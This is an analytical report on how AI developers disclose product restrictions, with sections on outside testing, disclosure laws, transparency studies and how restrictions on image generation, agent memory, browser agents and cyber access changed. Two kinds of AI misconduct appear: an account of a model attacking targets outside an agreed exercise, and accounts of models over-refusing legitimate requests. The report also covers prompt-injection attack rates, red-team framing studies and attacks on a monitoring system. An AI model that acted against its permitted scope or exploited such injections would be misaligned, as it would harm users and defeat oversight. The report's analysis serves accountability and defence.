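| SecureBio on Astra | OpenAI | Pre-release, with and without safeguards | OpenAI | It did for Sol |
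| Four firms on Astra | OpenAI | Not stated | OpenAI | Not stated |
| Irregular on Astra | OpenAI | Not stated | OpenAI and Irregular | Yes |
| Apollo on Astra | OpenAI | Near-final | OpenAI | Not stated |
| CAISI on ChatGPT agent | Voluntary agreement | Released | OpenAI | Not stated |
| UK AISI on ChatGPT agent | Voluntary agreement | Mainly prototypes | OpenAI | Not stated |
| SecureBio on Gemini and Claude | SecureBio | Released | SecureBio | Yes |

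In these cases, the testers with the deepest access didn't write the published account. One tester wrote its own account of Gemini and Claude, but it had no special access. Several researchers have proposed ways for testers to have deep access and also write their own accounts.

### Proposals for deeper checking

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks or months on one system, sees some non-public information, and relies heavily on what the company says. They describe this level as the peak of current practice. At the next level, the auditor spends months interviewing staff, reading unredacted safety documents and repeating a sample of the company's own tests. The top two levels involve years of oversight with full access to the models, and at the highest the auditor could detect deliberate deception. Neither level was feasible when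 the proposal came out in January 2026.

The second level would make the biggest difference for product restrictions because it includes records of how the company made its decisions. An auditor could check, for example, whether anyone had extracted data from ChatGPT agent's memory before OpenAI turned the memory feature off. The auditor could also repeat a few tests to supply missing details, such as how many clips OpenAI used to measure the 100% recall of GPT-4o's voice classifier.

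Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that developers describe testers' access too loosely for readers to compare it. They distinguish three aspects of access (access to the model, information about it, and time) and define three levels, from ordinary queries with minimal information to full access to the model's internal workings. Time is often the tightest limit. For example, Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

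Shared definitions would make parts of the Astra card clearer. OpenAI writes that the four firms had "grey-box access", meaning feedback on which safeguards had blocked them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues use the same term for a limited view inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. A reader who knows only this second definition would overestimate what the firms could see.

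With wider access, a careless or malicious evaluator could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and the developer has to spend staff time on supervision. The authors think confidentiality agreements, restricted accounts and similar measures can manage these risks, as they do in other industries.

An embedded assessor works inside the company, with access like an employee's. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) trace the first case to March 2026, when a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The researcher found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had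 to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded assessors. How much the public gains will depend on the terms. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous access and a detailed public report at least every quarter. The assessor would have editorial control, though the company could remove sensitive information. It could not remove findings merely because it disliked them, and the assessor would tell readers whether any cuts affected the conclusions.

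The recommended minimum covers companies' internal use of AI: how they monitor their own agents, what those agents may do and how well the models are aligned. An assessor could cover all of this without examining any restrictions on customer products. Later assessments are meant to cover more, but for now an embedded assessor would be much better placed to explain another incident like the Hugging Face one than a product restriction such as ChatGPT's refusal to sing.

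### What the laws require

Three US states and the European Union have rules on what the largest developers must disclose.

| | Published | Sent to a regulator | Checked by outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Safety framework; a report on each new model, including its restrictions | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; serious incidents within 15 days | No audit |
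| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety framework | Periodic reports; serious incidents within 72 hours | No audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Safety framework, including how the company uses outside assessors | Serious incidents | Annual audit of compliance from 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Summaries, where needed | A full report on each model | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |

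*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the New York deadlines, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) gives the date of the first Illinois audits. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes the California summaries and lists New York's law among those that require private reports.

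California's law is the most relevant to system cards. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a developer must publish a new model's intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use. The developer can disclose these in a system card to comply. The phrase "generally applicable" may exclude limits that apply only to some people, such as OpenAI's stricter refusals for accounts it considers risky.

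Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition covers the worst outcomes behind Astra's cyber restrictions, but not an agent that empties one user's inbox or a voice model that imitates the person talking to it. It also excludes risks from information that is already public, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

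Illinois will be the first US state to require audits of these companies. The developer hires the auditor, as companies do for financial audits, and the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law. A company could pass by following its published procedures, even if those procedures led to a poorly chosen restriction.

### Whether a developer must give its reasons

None of the three state laws requires a developer to explain why it chose a particular product restriction. California's law requires OpenAI to disclose that general users can't get certain cyber help from Astra and to summarise its assessment of the risk. OpenAI doesn't have to say which finding led to the restriction, or why it preferred that restriction to a release for defenders only.

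The California law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. A developer could therefore break the law by making up a reason for a cyber restriction, but it is allowed to give no reason. This makes the reasons in system cards somewhat more trustworthy, but it may also encourage lawyers to cut them. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment.

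The EU code comes closest to requiring reasons. Developers that sign it agree to give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification of why a model's systemic risks are acceptable and a description of the safeguards and their limitations. The justification covers the whole release rather than any single restriction, but it would be hard to justify releasing a model like Astra without discussing its cyber limits. Signatories publish only a summary of the justification, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

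A company's own promises may matter more than the disclosure rules. California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If Illinois does the same, its auditors will have to check from 2028 whether developers keep those promises. OpenAI has promised in its Preparedness Framework to publish its reasoning for major deployments. If it keeps that promise in the framework it publishes under the Illinois law, an auditor could ask whether a system card like Astra's fulfils it.

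## Studies of what the documents disclose

From 2028, an Illinois auditor will be able to check whether a developer kept its published promises. Researchers who study system cards usually have only the published text, so most check whether it contains certain information. A high score means that the text gives readers the facts they need to judge a test or a safeguard, but the developer may still have chosen the wrong restriction.

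### A standard for chemical and biological tests

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard's 28 criteria apply to benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with scored answers) and cover the threat behind the test, how the developer built and graded it, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, the results, the comparison with human experts and the conclusions. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard is for judging the reporting, not the test or the developer's view of the risk.

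Three of the standard's creators, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), then applied it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They scored the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published in spring 2025, before the standard. For most benchmarks, two of the researchers judged each criterion separately, and all three then settled the disagreements. They sent the results to the companies for comment.

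On its best-reported benchmark, Anthropic met 11 of the 23 applicable criteria at least in part, while Google met 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 on one benchmark and 8 of 22 on another. The three companies often left out different information. Counting alternatives as one criterion, such as those for human and automated grading, there are 23 criteria in total, of which 16 were each met at least in part by at least one report. Each company could therefore improve a lot by reporting what the others do.

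One criterion is whether the developer gives a comparison that makes the score meaningful, such as the results of human experts. OpenAI and Anthropic met it for a virology test by reporting experts' scores. Google did not meet it, because it compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that the model had improved but not how it compared with experts. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's chart, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

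Another criterion is whether developers point out changes to a benchmark's usual method. OpenAI did this well for a test about laboratory procedures, explaining that it had replaced multiple-choice questions with open ones. It did less well on the virology test, where it asked for one correct answer per question and reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an increase in ability that the easier format had not shown. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's card came out, so OpenAI can't be blamed for not following it.

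The most important criterion for restrictions is whether a report states what result would have changed the developer's conclusion, and none of the three reports met it. Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out a dangerous ability. It gave thresholds for individual benchmarks but didn't explain which combination of results would have ruled that ability out. OpenAI has since partly met the criterion by publishing pass marks for its biology tests of GPT-6 Astra.

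The standard doesn't cover red teaming or trials with human participants. Reed and colleagues therefore didn't assess Anthropic's bioweapon-planning trial, which was a large part of the company's case for restricting Opus 4.

### Transparency scores for models and companies

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) automated the scoring. Their software searched the web for documents about each of 50 models, and three language models voted on whether the information on each topic was detailed, only mentioned or absent. The process cost less than $3. *AI Transparency Atlas* doesn't report how often the votes matched a human reader's judgement.

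The Atlas gives 45% of its weight to safety tests and critical risks, but only 4% to risk mitigations and 1% to red-team results. A developer could leave out both mitigations and red-team results and still score 95%. The totals for each topic are more informative than the overall scores. Deceptive behaviour is worth four points per model, and the 50 models together lost 148 of the 200 points available.

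xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic each scored about 80% in the Atlas. In the same month, xAI scored 14 out of 100 in Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, where it tied for last among 13 companies. The two results don't contradict each other. More than a third of the index's 100 indicators concern the resources behind a model, such as training data, computing power and energy, and many others concern how people use it. The Atlas puts much more weight on whether a developer discusses particular risks. Anyone who quotes a transparency score needs to explain what it counts.

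The index's average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google six and Anthropic five. Wan and colleagues describe this as a decline in transparency, and some companies did stop disclosing information they had previously shared. But the researchers also made several indicators stricter, added 55 new ones and kept only nine unchanged. The comparison has the same weakness as Anthropic's successive attack rates for its Chrome extension, because both the test and its subject changed between measurements.

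A company's effort also affects its score. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then respond, and scores rose by almost ten points on average after those exchanges. OpenAI and Google wrote their own submissions, while the researchers compiled Anthropic's from public sources. Microsoft declined to take part.

Several of the indicators concern restrictions. A company earns one point for disclosing which safeguards address which risks, another for measuring what the safeguards achieve, and a third for publishing the code and prompts others need to repeat the measurement. It earns further points for stating which uses, users and model behaviours it prohibits. None of the 100 indicators covers the company's reasons for choosing those limits. A disclosure like OpenAI's table of risks and safeguards for GPT-4o would earn the first of these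 points, whether or not a finding led to each safeguard.

### Restrictions on agents and downloadable models

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers restrictions more closely. It records 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, including when the agent needs approval, whether the user can stop it and whether it runs in an isolated environment. Seven researchers filled in the entries from public documents and product demos, and a colleague checked each one. The developers had four weeks to send corrections, but only four companies made substantive comments.

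The researchers looked for public information on 30 agents in eight safety fields and found none for 135 of the 240 entries. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields. Only four products had agent-specific system cards: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Nine agents had documented isolation, and nine had no documented guardrails. Four browser agents asked for approval only before risky steps such as payments, while Perplexity's Comet continued on its own once it had started a task.

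Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, so their index can record that a product asks for confirmation, but not how often it does so when it should. OpenAI measured that rate for Operator. An empty field in the index means only that the researchers found nothing, so the agent may have a safeguard that its developer never described.

The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry shows how hard it is to keep such records accurate. According to one field, OpenAI disabled memory at launch, but according to another, the agent can access past chats and stored memories. OpenAI may have changed the feature, or the second field may describe ChatGPT in general, but the entry doesn't explain the difference. Under outside testing, the entry lists SecureBio but omits the US and UK government institutes, although OpenAI had described the institutes' findings and its own fixes in September 2025.

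Developers of models that anyone can download can't close a user's account or filter requests, so they mostly have to rely on written rules to restrict use. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Almost all had a model card, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. More than 60% came with permissive software licences, which leave little legal room for such a policy. The cards often included a warning that the model might produce harmful content, but didn't describe any test or the conditions in which its safety training fails.

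### Changes to the rules behind the restrictions

When a developer justifies a restriction by citing its safety framework, readers need to know what the framework required at the time. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how easily readers can follow changes to these frameworks. It traces each commitment from one version to the next and marks substantive changes, such as those to its scope, its strength or who must act. It then checks whether the company disclosed each change in its own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post.

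Some accounts mention only a general type of change. A company might write that it made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive without saying which ones it loosened. Changes described this vaguely count as undisclosed under the strict measure and as disclosed under the lenient one. Across eight revisions that came with an account, 64% of the 392 substantive changes were undisclosed on the strict measure and 30% on the lenient one. The table combines the study's figures for each of the four companies.

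| Company | Revisions | Substantive changes | Undisclosed, strict | Undisclosed, lenient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2 | 165 | 62% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 59 | 63% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 21 | 86% | 62% |

The figures are unfair to Anthropic in that they leave out five other revisions, which the study counts as fully disclosed because Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every edit. However, it published no such copy for the largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0, which came shortly before it decided how to release Claude Mythos Preview. Google's version 3.1 had no press release but had the lowest undisclosed rate of the eight on both measures, at 48% and 11%, which suggests that readers can learn more from a changelog than from an announcement.

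Including changes by companies that gave no account, 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated one. On the strict measure, companies failed to disclose 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. For example, Google DeepMind once set a threshold at AI that substantially speeds up research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024 rates. It later removed the number and the dates, and its announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened". Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, since changelog writers may be keener to describe what they have added.

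The 30% figure is more reliable than the 64% one because the Claude models that coded the documents gave mostly matching results on which changes the companies had not mentioned at all, but often differing results on whether a mention was specific enough. These models, made by Anthropic, did the first round of coding and the reliability checks. Zhu, who wrote the coding rules, settled the disputes, and no other person coded the documents independently. Counting by section instead of by commitment lowers the strict rate from 64% to 49% and the lenient rate from 30% to 20%.

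California requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks. Zhu argues that they should also have to list each change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Without such a list, auditors might check a company only against its latest and possibly weaker promises. A marked-up copy would satisfy Zhu's proposal, but readers would still have to work out which edits matter.

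### What the scores leave out

The studies differ in how much they cover restrictions, and none of them judges whether a restriction was a good choice.

| Study | Sample | Coverage of restrictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reed and colleagues | 3 model reports | None |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 50 models | Slight, through topics such as unsuitable uses |
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies | Prohibited uses, users and behaviours; measured effects of safeguards |
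| Staufer and colleagues | 30 agents | Approvals, stop controls, isolation and other guardrails |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 model cards | Policies on acceptable use |
| Zhu | 12 framework revisions | Promises about safeguards, not limits on particular products |

A developer could describe a test perfectly and still choose a restriction that does nothing about the problem the test revealed. Turning off memory in ChatGPT agent was a sensible restriction, even though OpenAI described the finding behind it poorly by any measure. Judging a restriction requires comparing it with alternatives, such as asking users to confirm actions or releasing the product more narrowly, and estimating what each would prevent and what users would lose.

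### What red teamers are told to look for

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six red-teaming exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. The organisers had published examples of harmful behaviour from only three of them. In some exercises, testers short of time kept returning to whatever was easiest to break, which left harder risks untested. The researchers thought red teaming could be useful, but argued that presenting it as an answer to every risk verged on "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them much. They listed questions that organisers should answer, including what instructions the testers received.

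Some of that criticism is now out of date. Developers publish attack success rates for some products, sometimes with and without safeguards, and name many of their outside testers. California requires the largest developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. But there is still little agreement on how to report a red-team exercise, and STREAM doesn't cover the subject.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, November 2026), by a group that included three of the same researchers, measured how much the instructions matter. The study started with five real sets of instructions for human testers, including sets from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set to name one of three kinds of harm (physical, psychological or harm to people's autonomy) at one of three levels of detail, which produced 45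 versions. For each version, an attacking model wrote 100 prompts and refined them against each of five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. The attacking model, the refinement method and the judge stayed the same throughout. After discarding failed responses, the researchers had 20,812 results.

They used a statistical model to estimate how much each choice typically changed the odds of success (successes divided by failures). Switching to a different kind of harm changed the odds by a factor of about 1.24, and switching to a different target model changed them by about 1.31. Roughly 17% of attacks succeeded overall, so a typical shift in the kind of harm would raise the rate to about 20%, and a typical shift in the target model would raise it to about 21%. The kind of harm testers were told to look for therefore mattered nearly as much as the model they attacked.

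Part of this effect is real, since a model can be weaker against psychological harm than physical harm, and a good test should reveal that. The two factors are also rough estimates because they rest on only three kinds of harm and five target models. The level of detail in the instructions is more troubling because it changed results within a single kind of harm. When the instructions named only physical harm, 13.9% of attacks on one target, GLM-5.2, succeeded. When they specified loss of life, 5.1% did. More specific requests seem to have triggered more refusals.

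Instructions with examples had a higher success rate than those without, 21.7% compared with 14.4%. This evidence is weaker because the original sets with examples also differed from those without in other ways. All the attackers were language models, and people may respond differently to the same instructions. The main patterns held when the researchers used a stronger commercial model as the attacker and as the target.

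Feffer and colleagues conclude that an attack success rate is "uninterpretable" without the instructions given to the attackers, which is too strong for comparisons within one test. Anthropic ran the same browser attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, so whatever it had told the attackers applied to both results. The conclusion fits much better when a card gives a single rate or reports that testers found nothing. OpenAI writes that none of four outside firms found a severe jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra, but if it had asked them to concentrate on complete cyberattacks, they might have spent little time on smaller forbidden tasks. Readers can't interpret the firms' result without knowing what they were looking for.

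Publishing testers' instructions word for word could help attackers, so the researchers suggest that developers describe them instead. Developers could state, for example, which harms they named, how narrowly they defined those harms, whether they included examples and what they told testers not to do. The researchers identified 13 such features by reviewing 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, and a developer could cover most of them in a paragraph.

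### Matching the evidence to the claim

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a leading machine learning conference tie the strength of a safety claim to the evidence that others can examine. Authors would list each safety claim in their paper, along with the version tested, the conditions and the uncertainty. The evidence required would depend on the type of claim. To support a refusal rate, authors would have to provide the prompts, the scoring rules and the instructions for the judge. To support a claim that red teamers found no dangerous ability above a threshold, they would have to provide the test procedure and the reasons for the threshold, which the researchers say developers almost never publish.

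The proposal has three levels of access:

- **Public:** Anyone can get the material needed to repeat the test. The authors can make the claim at full strength.
- **Controlled:** A confidential panel or approved auditors see the material, and the public gets a summary. The authors can make a strong but qualified claim.
- **Restricted:** Nobody outside can see the material. The authors can mention the result as background, but can't use it to argue that a model is safe to release.

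Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the rule that others must be able to repeat a developer's tests doesn't require the developer to publish them. The most important tests, such as those for help with biological weapons, are often the most dangerous to publish. Other fields already review sensitive material privately. Medical ethics boards review patients' data in confidence, and security teams examine software flaws before the public hears of them. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that a developer should make a weaker claim if it can't show its evidence even to a trusted panel.

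This reply addresses the risk of publication well but the shortage of reviewers less well. Few people have the right expertise, and many of them have worked with the companies. The proposal would shrink the pool further by excluding reviewers who had collaborated with the authors in the previous five years. Its pilot would cover at most five papers per conference.

System cards pose a bigger problem, because developers can publish them without a conference's approval. The researchers argue that companies value the credibility of peer review. That may be true of their research papers, but a company can launch a product without peer review. Under the proposed rules, OpenAI couldn't use its unpublished Safeguards Report to argue in a peer-reviewed paper that Astra's safeguards are sufficient unless a panel or auditor had seen the underlying evidence, but it could still make that argument in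 a system card.

Developers could still adopt the controlled level voluntarily. McCaslin and colleagues recommend a version of it for chemical and biological tests, in which the developer gives sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in the card. An outside body could likewise confirm that a particular attack succeeded before a restriction and failed afterwards, without revealing how the attack worked.

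## How restrictions and their stated reasons changed after launch

Proof that an attack worked before a restriction and failed afterwards would be as useful when a developer removes the restriction as when it adds one. If a finding justified the restriction, the developer should have a new finding when it lifts it, such as a test showing that the old attack now fails even without the restriction. A restriction based on a judgement or a company rule can end when the company changes its mind, but readers can still ask why it did.

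Developers may loosen a restriction because they have learned from how people use the product, or because they want to sell more of it. Often both reasons apply, since the customers who complain about refusals are also the ones who pay. But the two motives should lead to different behavior. A company that is learning from use will have data from the restricted period and will sometimes tighten restrictions too. A company under commercial pressure will tend to loosen them around its own launches or a rival's, and may schedule the next change before it has seen the results of the last.

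### Images and video of real people

OpenAI has changed its rules on depicting real people several times since 2022, and not always in the same direction.

| Date | Product | Rule | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | DALL-E 2 | No realistic faces in uploads and no public figures; from September, users could upload and edit faces | Deepfakes, then better filters and requests from users |
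| 2023 | DALL-E 3 | No public figures | The model drew them without being asked |
| March 2025 | GPT-4o image generation | Public figures allowed unless they opt out | Blanket refusals went too far |
| September 2025 | Sora 2 (video) | Living people only with their consent | Misuse of people's likenesses |
| 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 | No deceptive or sexual deepfakes | More realistic pictures |

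The DALL-E 3 rule on public figures has the clearest supporting finding. In the system card, which OwnYourAI reposted, OpenAI reports that an early version occasionally drew public figures the user hadn't named, as red teamers had also found. "Based on these learnings", OpenAI added refusals in ChatGPT, a longer blocklist of names and a classifier that removed generated images of public figures. The classifier is especially well suited to this problem, because a blocklist can't catch a public figure the user didn't name.

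OpenAI dropped the general ban in March 2025, when it built image generation into GPT-4o. Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, defended the new rules in a post that BGR quoted at length. Jang wrote that the old model had refused requests to make someone heavier or make their eyes look more Asian, and that these refusals wrongly implied the traits were offensive. Jang acknowledged that the rules on public figures were tricky where news and satire are hard to tell apart.

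These are decent examples of over-refusal, but they concern physical traits more than famous people, and they don't address the 2023 finding. OpenAI had changed its judgement and decided that a picture of a public figure wasn't harmful in itself. It could have supported that change with the share of refused requests that were legitimate and, later, the number of harmful fakes that got through.

The change also moved some enforcement from the product to users and public figures. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* forbids users to edit a picture of a real person without that person's explicit consent, but an image model cannot check whether consent exists. Public figures must use the opt-out to protect themselves. Some firm blocks remained. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images* listed stronger protections for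 children and filters on extreme propaganda.

With Sora 2, OpenAI returned to a stricter rule. Users couldn't upload photos of realistic people, and a living person could appear only after recording themselves and giving permission. Historical figures were exempt at first. OpenAI tightened the limits in October 2025, after users had made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and his estate asked the company to stop the app from depicting him.

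By OpenAI's account, the risk has grown since it relaxed its rule on public figures in 2025. *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, the April 2026 system card, warns that without safeguards, greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes. *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, the September card, repeats the warning almost word for word, this time comparing the new model with 2.0. It also changes "strong protections" to "protections", which may just be an edit. OpenAI screens the request, any uploaded pictures and the finished image. Because it relaxed the rule for a less realistic generator, the case for doing so needs new evidence as the pictures improve.

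People were generating more than 3 billion images a week in early September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), and 4 billion a week by 4 November, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If one in a million of those 4 billion images were a harmful fake, there would be 4,000 harmful fakes a week.

In December 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published an outside test, *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes*, in which ChatGPT's new image generator readily produced fake front pages of real newspapers with false claims about European leaders. A ban on pictures of politicians might not have prevented this, since a front page can mislead through its headline alone. But the result suggests that the remaining filters miss an obvious kind of political deception. If OpenAI is learning from deployment,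 it should be able to publish how often its filters miss images like these and how that rate has changed since March 2025.

### ChatGPT agent's memory and network access

In the July 2025 card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI presents both of the agent's new limits as provisional. It writes that it will disable memory and restrict the terminal's network access "at launch", and that it may revisit each decision. It says the same about watch mode, and adds that it would consider progress on other safeguards and lessons from deployment. It names no such factors for memory or the terminal.

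It isn't clear whether or when OpenAI lifted the memory limit. The AI Agent Index has conflicting entries on whether the agent could read stored memories by the end of 2025. If it could, OpenAI lifted the limit within six months. The card describes the product at launch and has no change log, so it doesn't show whether the limit changed.

A developer would need better evidence to turn memory back on than it needed to turn it off, because with memory on, the safety of the user's stored data would depend on how well the model resists prompt injections.

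OpenAI's newer models are much better at resisting hidden instructions than the agent was in July 2025. OpenAI reports in the Astra card that the share its model resisted in an internal test rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or by a factor of about 18. This would be reasonable grounds to relax a limit on an agent running Astra. But OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker similar to the one in the test, and the overall rate doesn't show how much an attacker could extract from memory when an attempt succeeds.

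An assistant that remembers its user is more useful and harder to leave, so there is a clear commercial motive for turning memory on. A test of data theft with memory on, run before the change, would be good evidence that memory was safe enough to turn on. OpenAI could publish the same test for the terminal with the network restriction removed. Users can partly check whether either limit still applies by asking the agent about an old chat or telling it to download a file from an ordinary website, but this won't show them why a limit changed.

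### Claude in Chrome's blocked sites and approvals

Of these four cases, the end of the Claude in Chrome pilot comes closest to a developer lifting a restriction because of new evidence. Anthropic limited access in August 2025 because attacks succeeded too often, and it cited much lower attack rates when it announced general availability a year later. It had set no target rate, but the evidence addressed the original reason for the limit.

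Claude in Chrome also kept its beta label after general availability. According to the extension's safety page, by November 2026 Anthropic offered it on all paid plans but still described it as "in beta in the Chrome browser".

The change to the block list is less well documented. Anthropic still blocks adult and pirated content. It also blocked financial sites during the pilot, but Claude now asks for permission before opening one. The page doesn't give a date or reason for the change, so it's unclear whether it came before or after the August results.

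Anthropic could make a reasonable argument for it. Better defences reduce the chance that an attack on a banking site succeeds, but not the damage it can do. If a hijacked session on a banking site does 50 times as much harm as one elsewhere, the rate of successful attacks would have to fall to a fiftieth of its earlier level before banking sites were as safe as ordinary sites had been. On the August 2026 test, the rate fell by a factor of about 56 between Opus 4.5 with older safeguards and Fable 5 with the newest ones. The argument could therefore hold, depending on how much more harm an attack on a bank account does.

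But asking for permission doesn't protect users in the same way as blocking financial sites. Claude asks before it visits a site, but a malicious instruction may appear later, perhaps in an email in another tab. Anthropic also strongly advises people not to use the extension to manage financial accounts, and prohibits Claude from trading stocks. Customers may have wanted Claude to read a statement or download an invoice, which would be a sensible reason to allow visits. To show that safety results had made it possible to lift the block, Anthropic would have to publish attack rates on simulated financial sites from before the change. If there were many complaints about the block and no such test, that would suggest commercial pressure.

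The new default for approving actions may matter more than the banking rule. The pilot relied on Claude asking users before high-risk actions. Many users now get a side panel that runs Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and starts in a mode called "Automatically approve". In this mode, Claude checks each action for risk and hidden instructions, carries out those it considers lower-risk, and blocks or pauses the rest. Users can switch to approving every action themselves.

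Automatic approval may well be an improvement, since people who have to approve dozens of harmless steps tend to stop reading them. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the attack success rate it reports for Opus 4.8 covers automatic approval. The most useful figure would be the share of harmful actions the automatic check lets through, compared with the share users approve when asked.

Anthropic has made one default stricter for sensitive data. The extension is off by default in organisations that have turned on Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. If an owner enables the extension, Claude can't open any site until the owner allows specific sites or changes the default site policy.

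### Cyber access before and after Astra

OpenAI had already widened access to cyber capabilities twice in 2026 before it released GPT-6 Astra.

| Date in 2026 | Access | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 June | A few partners get the GPT-5.6 models | A request from the US government |
| 9 July | Wider launch of GPT-5.6 | A plan for broad access |
| August | Vetted defenders get GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer blocks, or GPT-5.6-Cyber | Blocks on legitimate work |
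| 3 September | Astra's release begins, with its advanced cyber abilities held back | The Critical rating |
| 5 November | Selected customers get GPT-6 Cyber, and more defenders can test Astra | Help for defenders |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company began with a small group in June at the government's request, after showing officials its plans and the models' capabilities. The limit didn't come from a published test result. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) for the wider launch 13 days later. To assess that change, an outsider would need to know what had worried the government and whether officials agreed that the worry had been resolved.

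In August, OpenAI removed some filters for Daybreak Blue users. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that these filters could block work such as responding to a break-in. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been running into high refusal rates on the leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol still refused some requests, such as testing the defences of live systems, so OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less and offered it through a stricter tier, Daybreak Red.

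OpenAI has good evidence that the old limits hindered defensive work, since Sol completed far more defensive requests with Daybreak Blue than under standard access. But this doesn't show that lifting the limits was safe, which depends on how well OpenAI vets users. An obvious measure of that is how often OpenAI has caught approved users misusing their access.

GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many servers. That was more than five times as many Linux exploits as in a July study with Sol. These results are equally strong reasons to give the model to defenders and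 to withhold it from everyone else.

OpenAI therefore kept access narrow. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026) says customers need Daybreak Red and a further approval for the model, and organisations must use single sign-on and multi-factor authentication. It also repeats a report that OpenAI rates the model Critical. OpenAI also published a system card for the model. Its launch post, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, emphasises that the company trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set. That is the right problem to work on, because the UK AI Security Institute had seen Astra attack targets outside an exercise. The most convincing evidence of progress would come from the institute repeating that test on GPT-6 Cyber.

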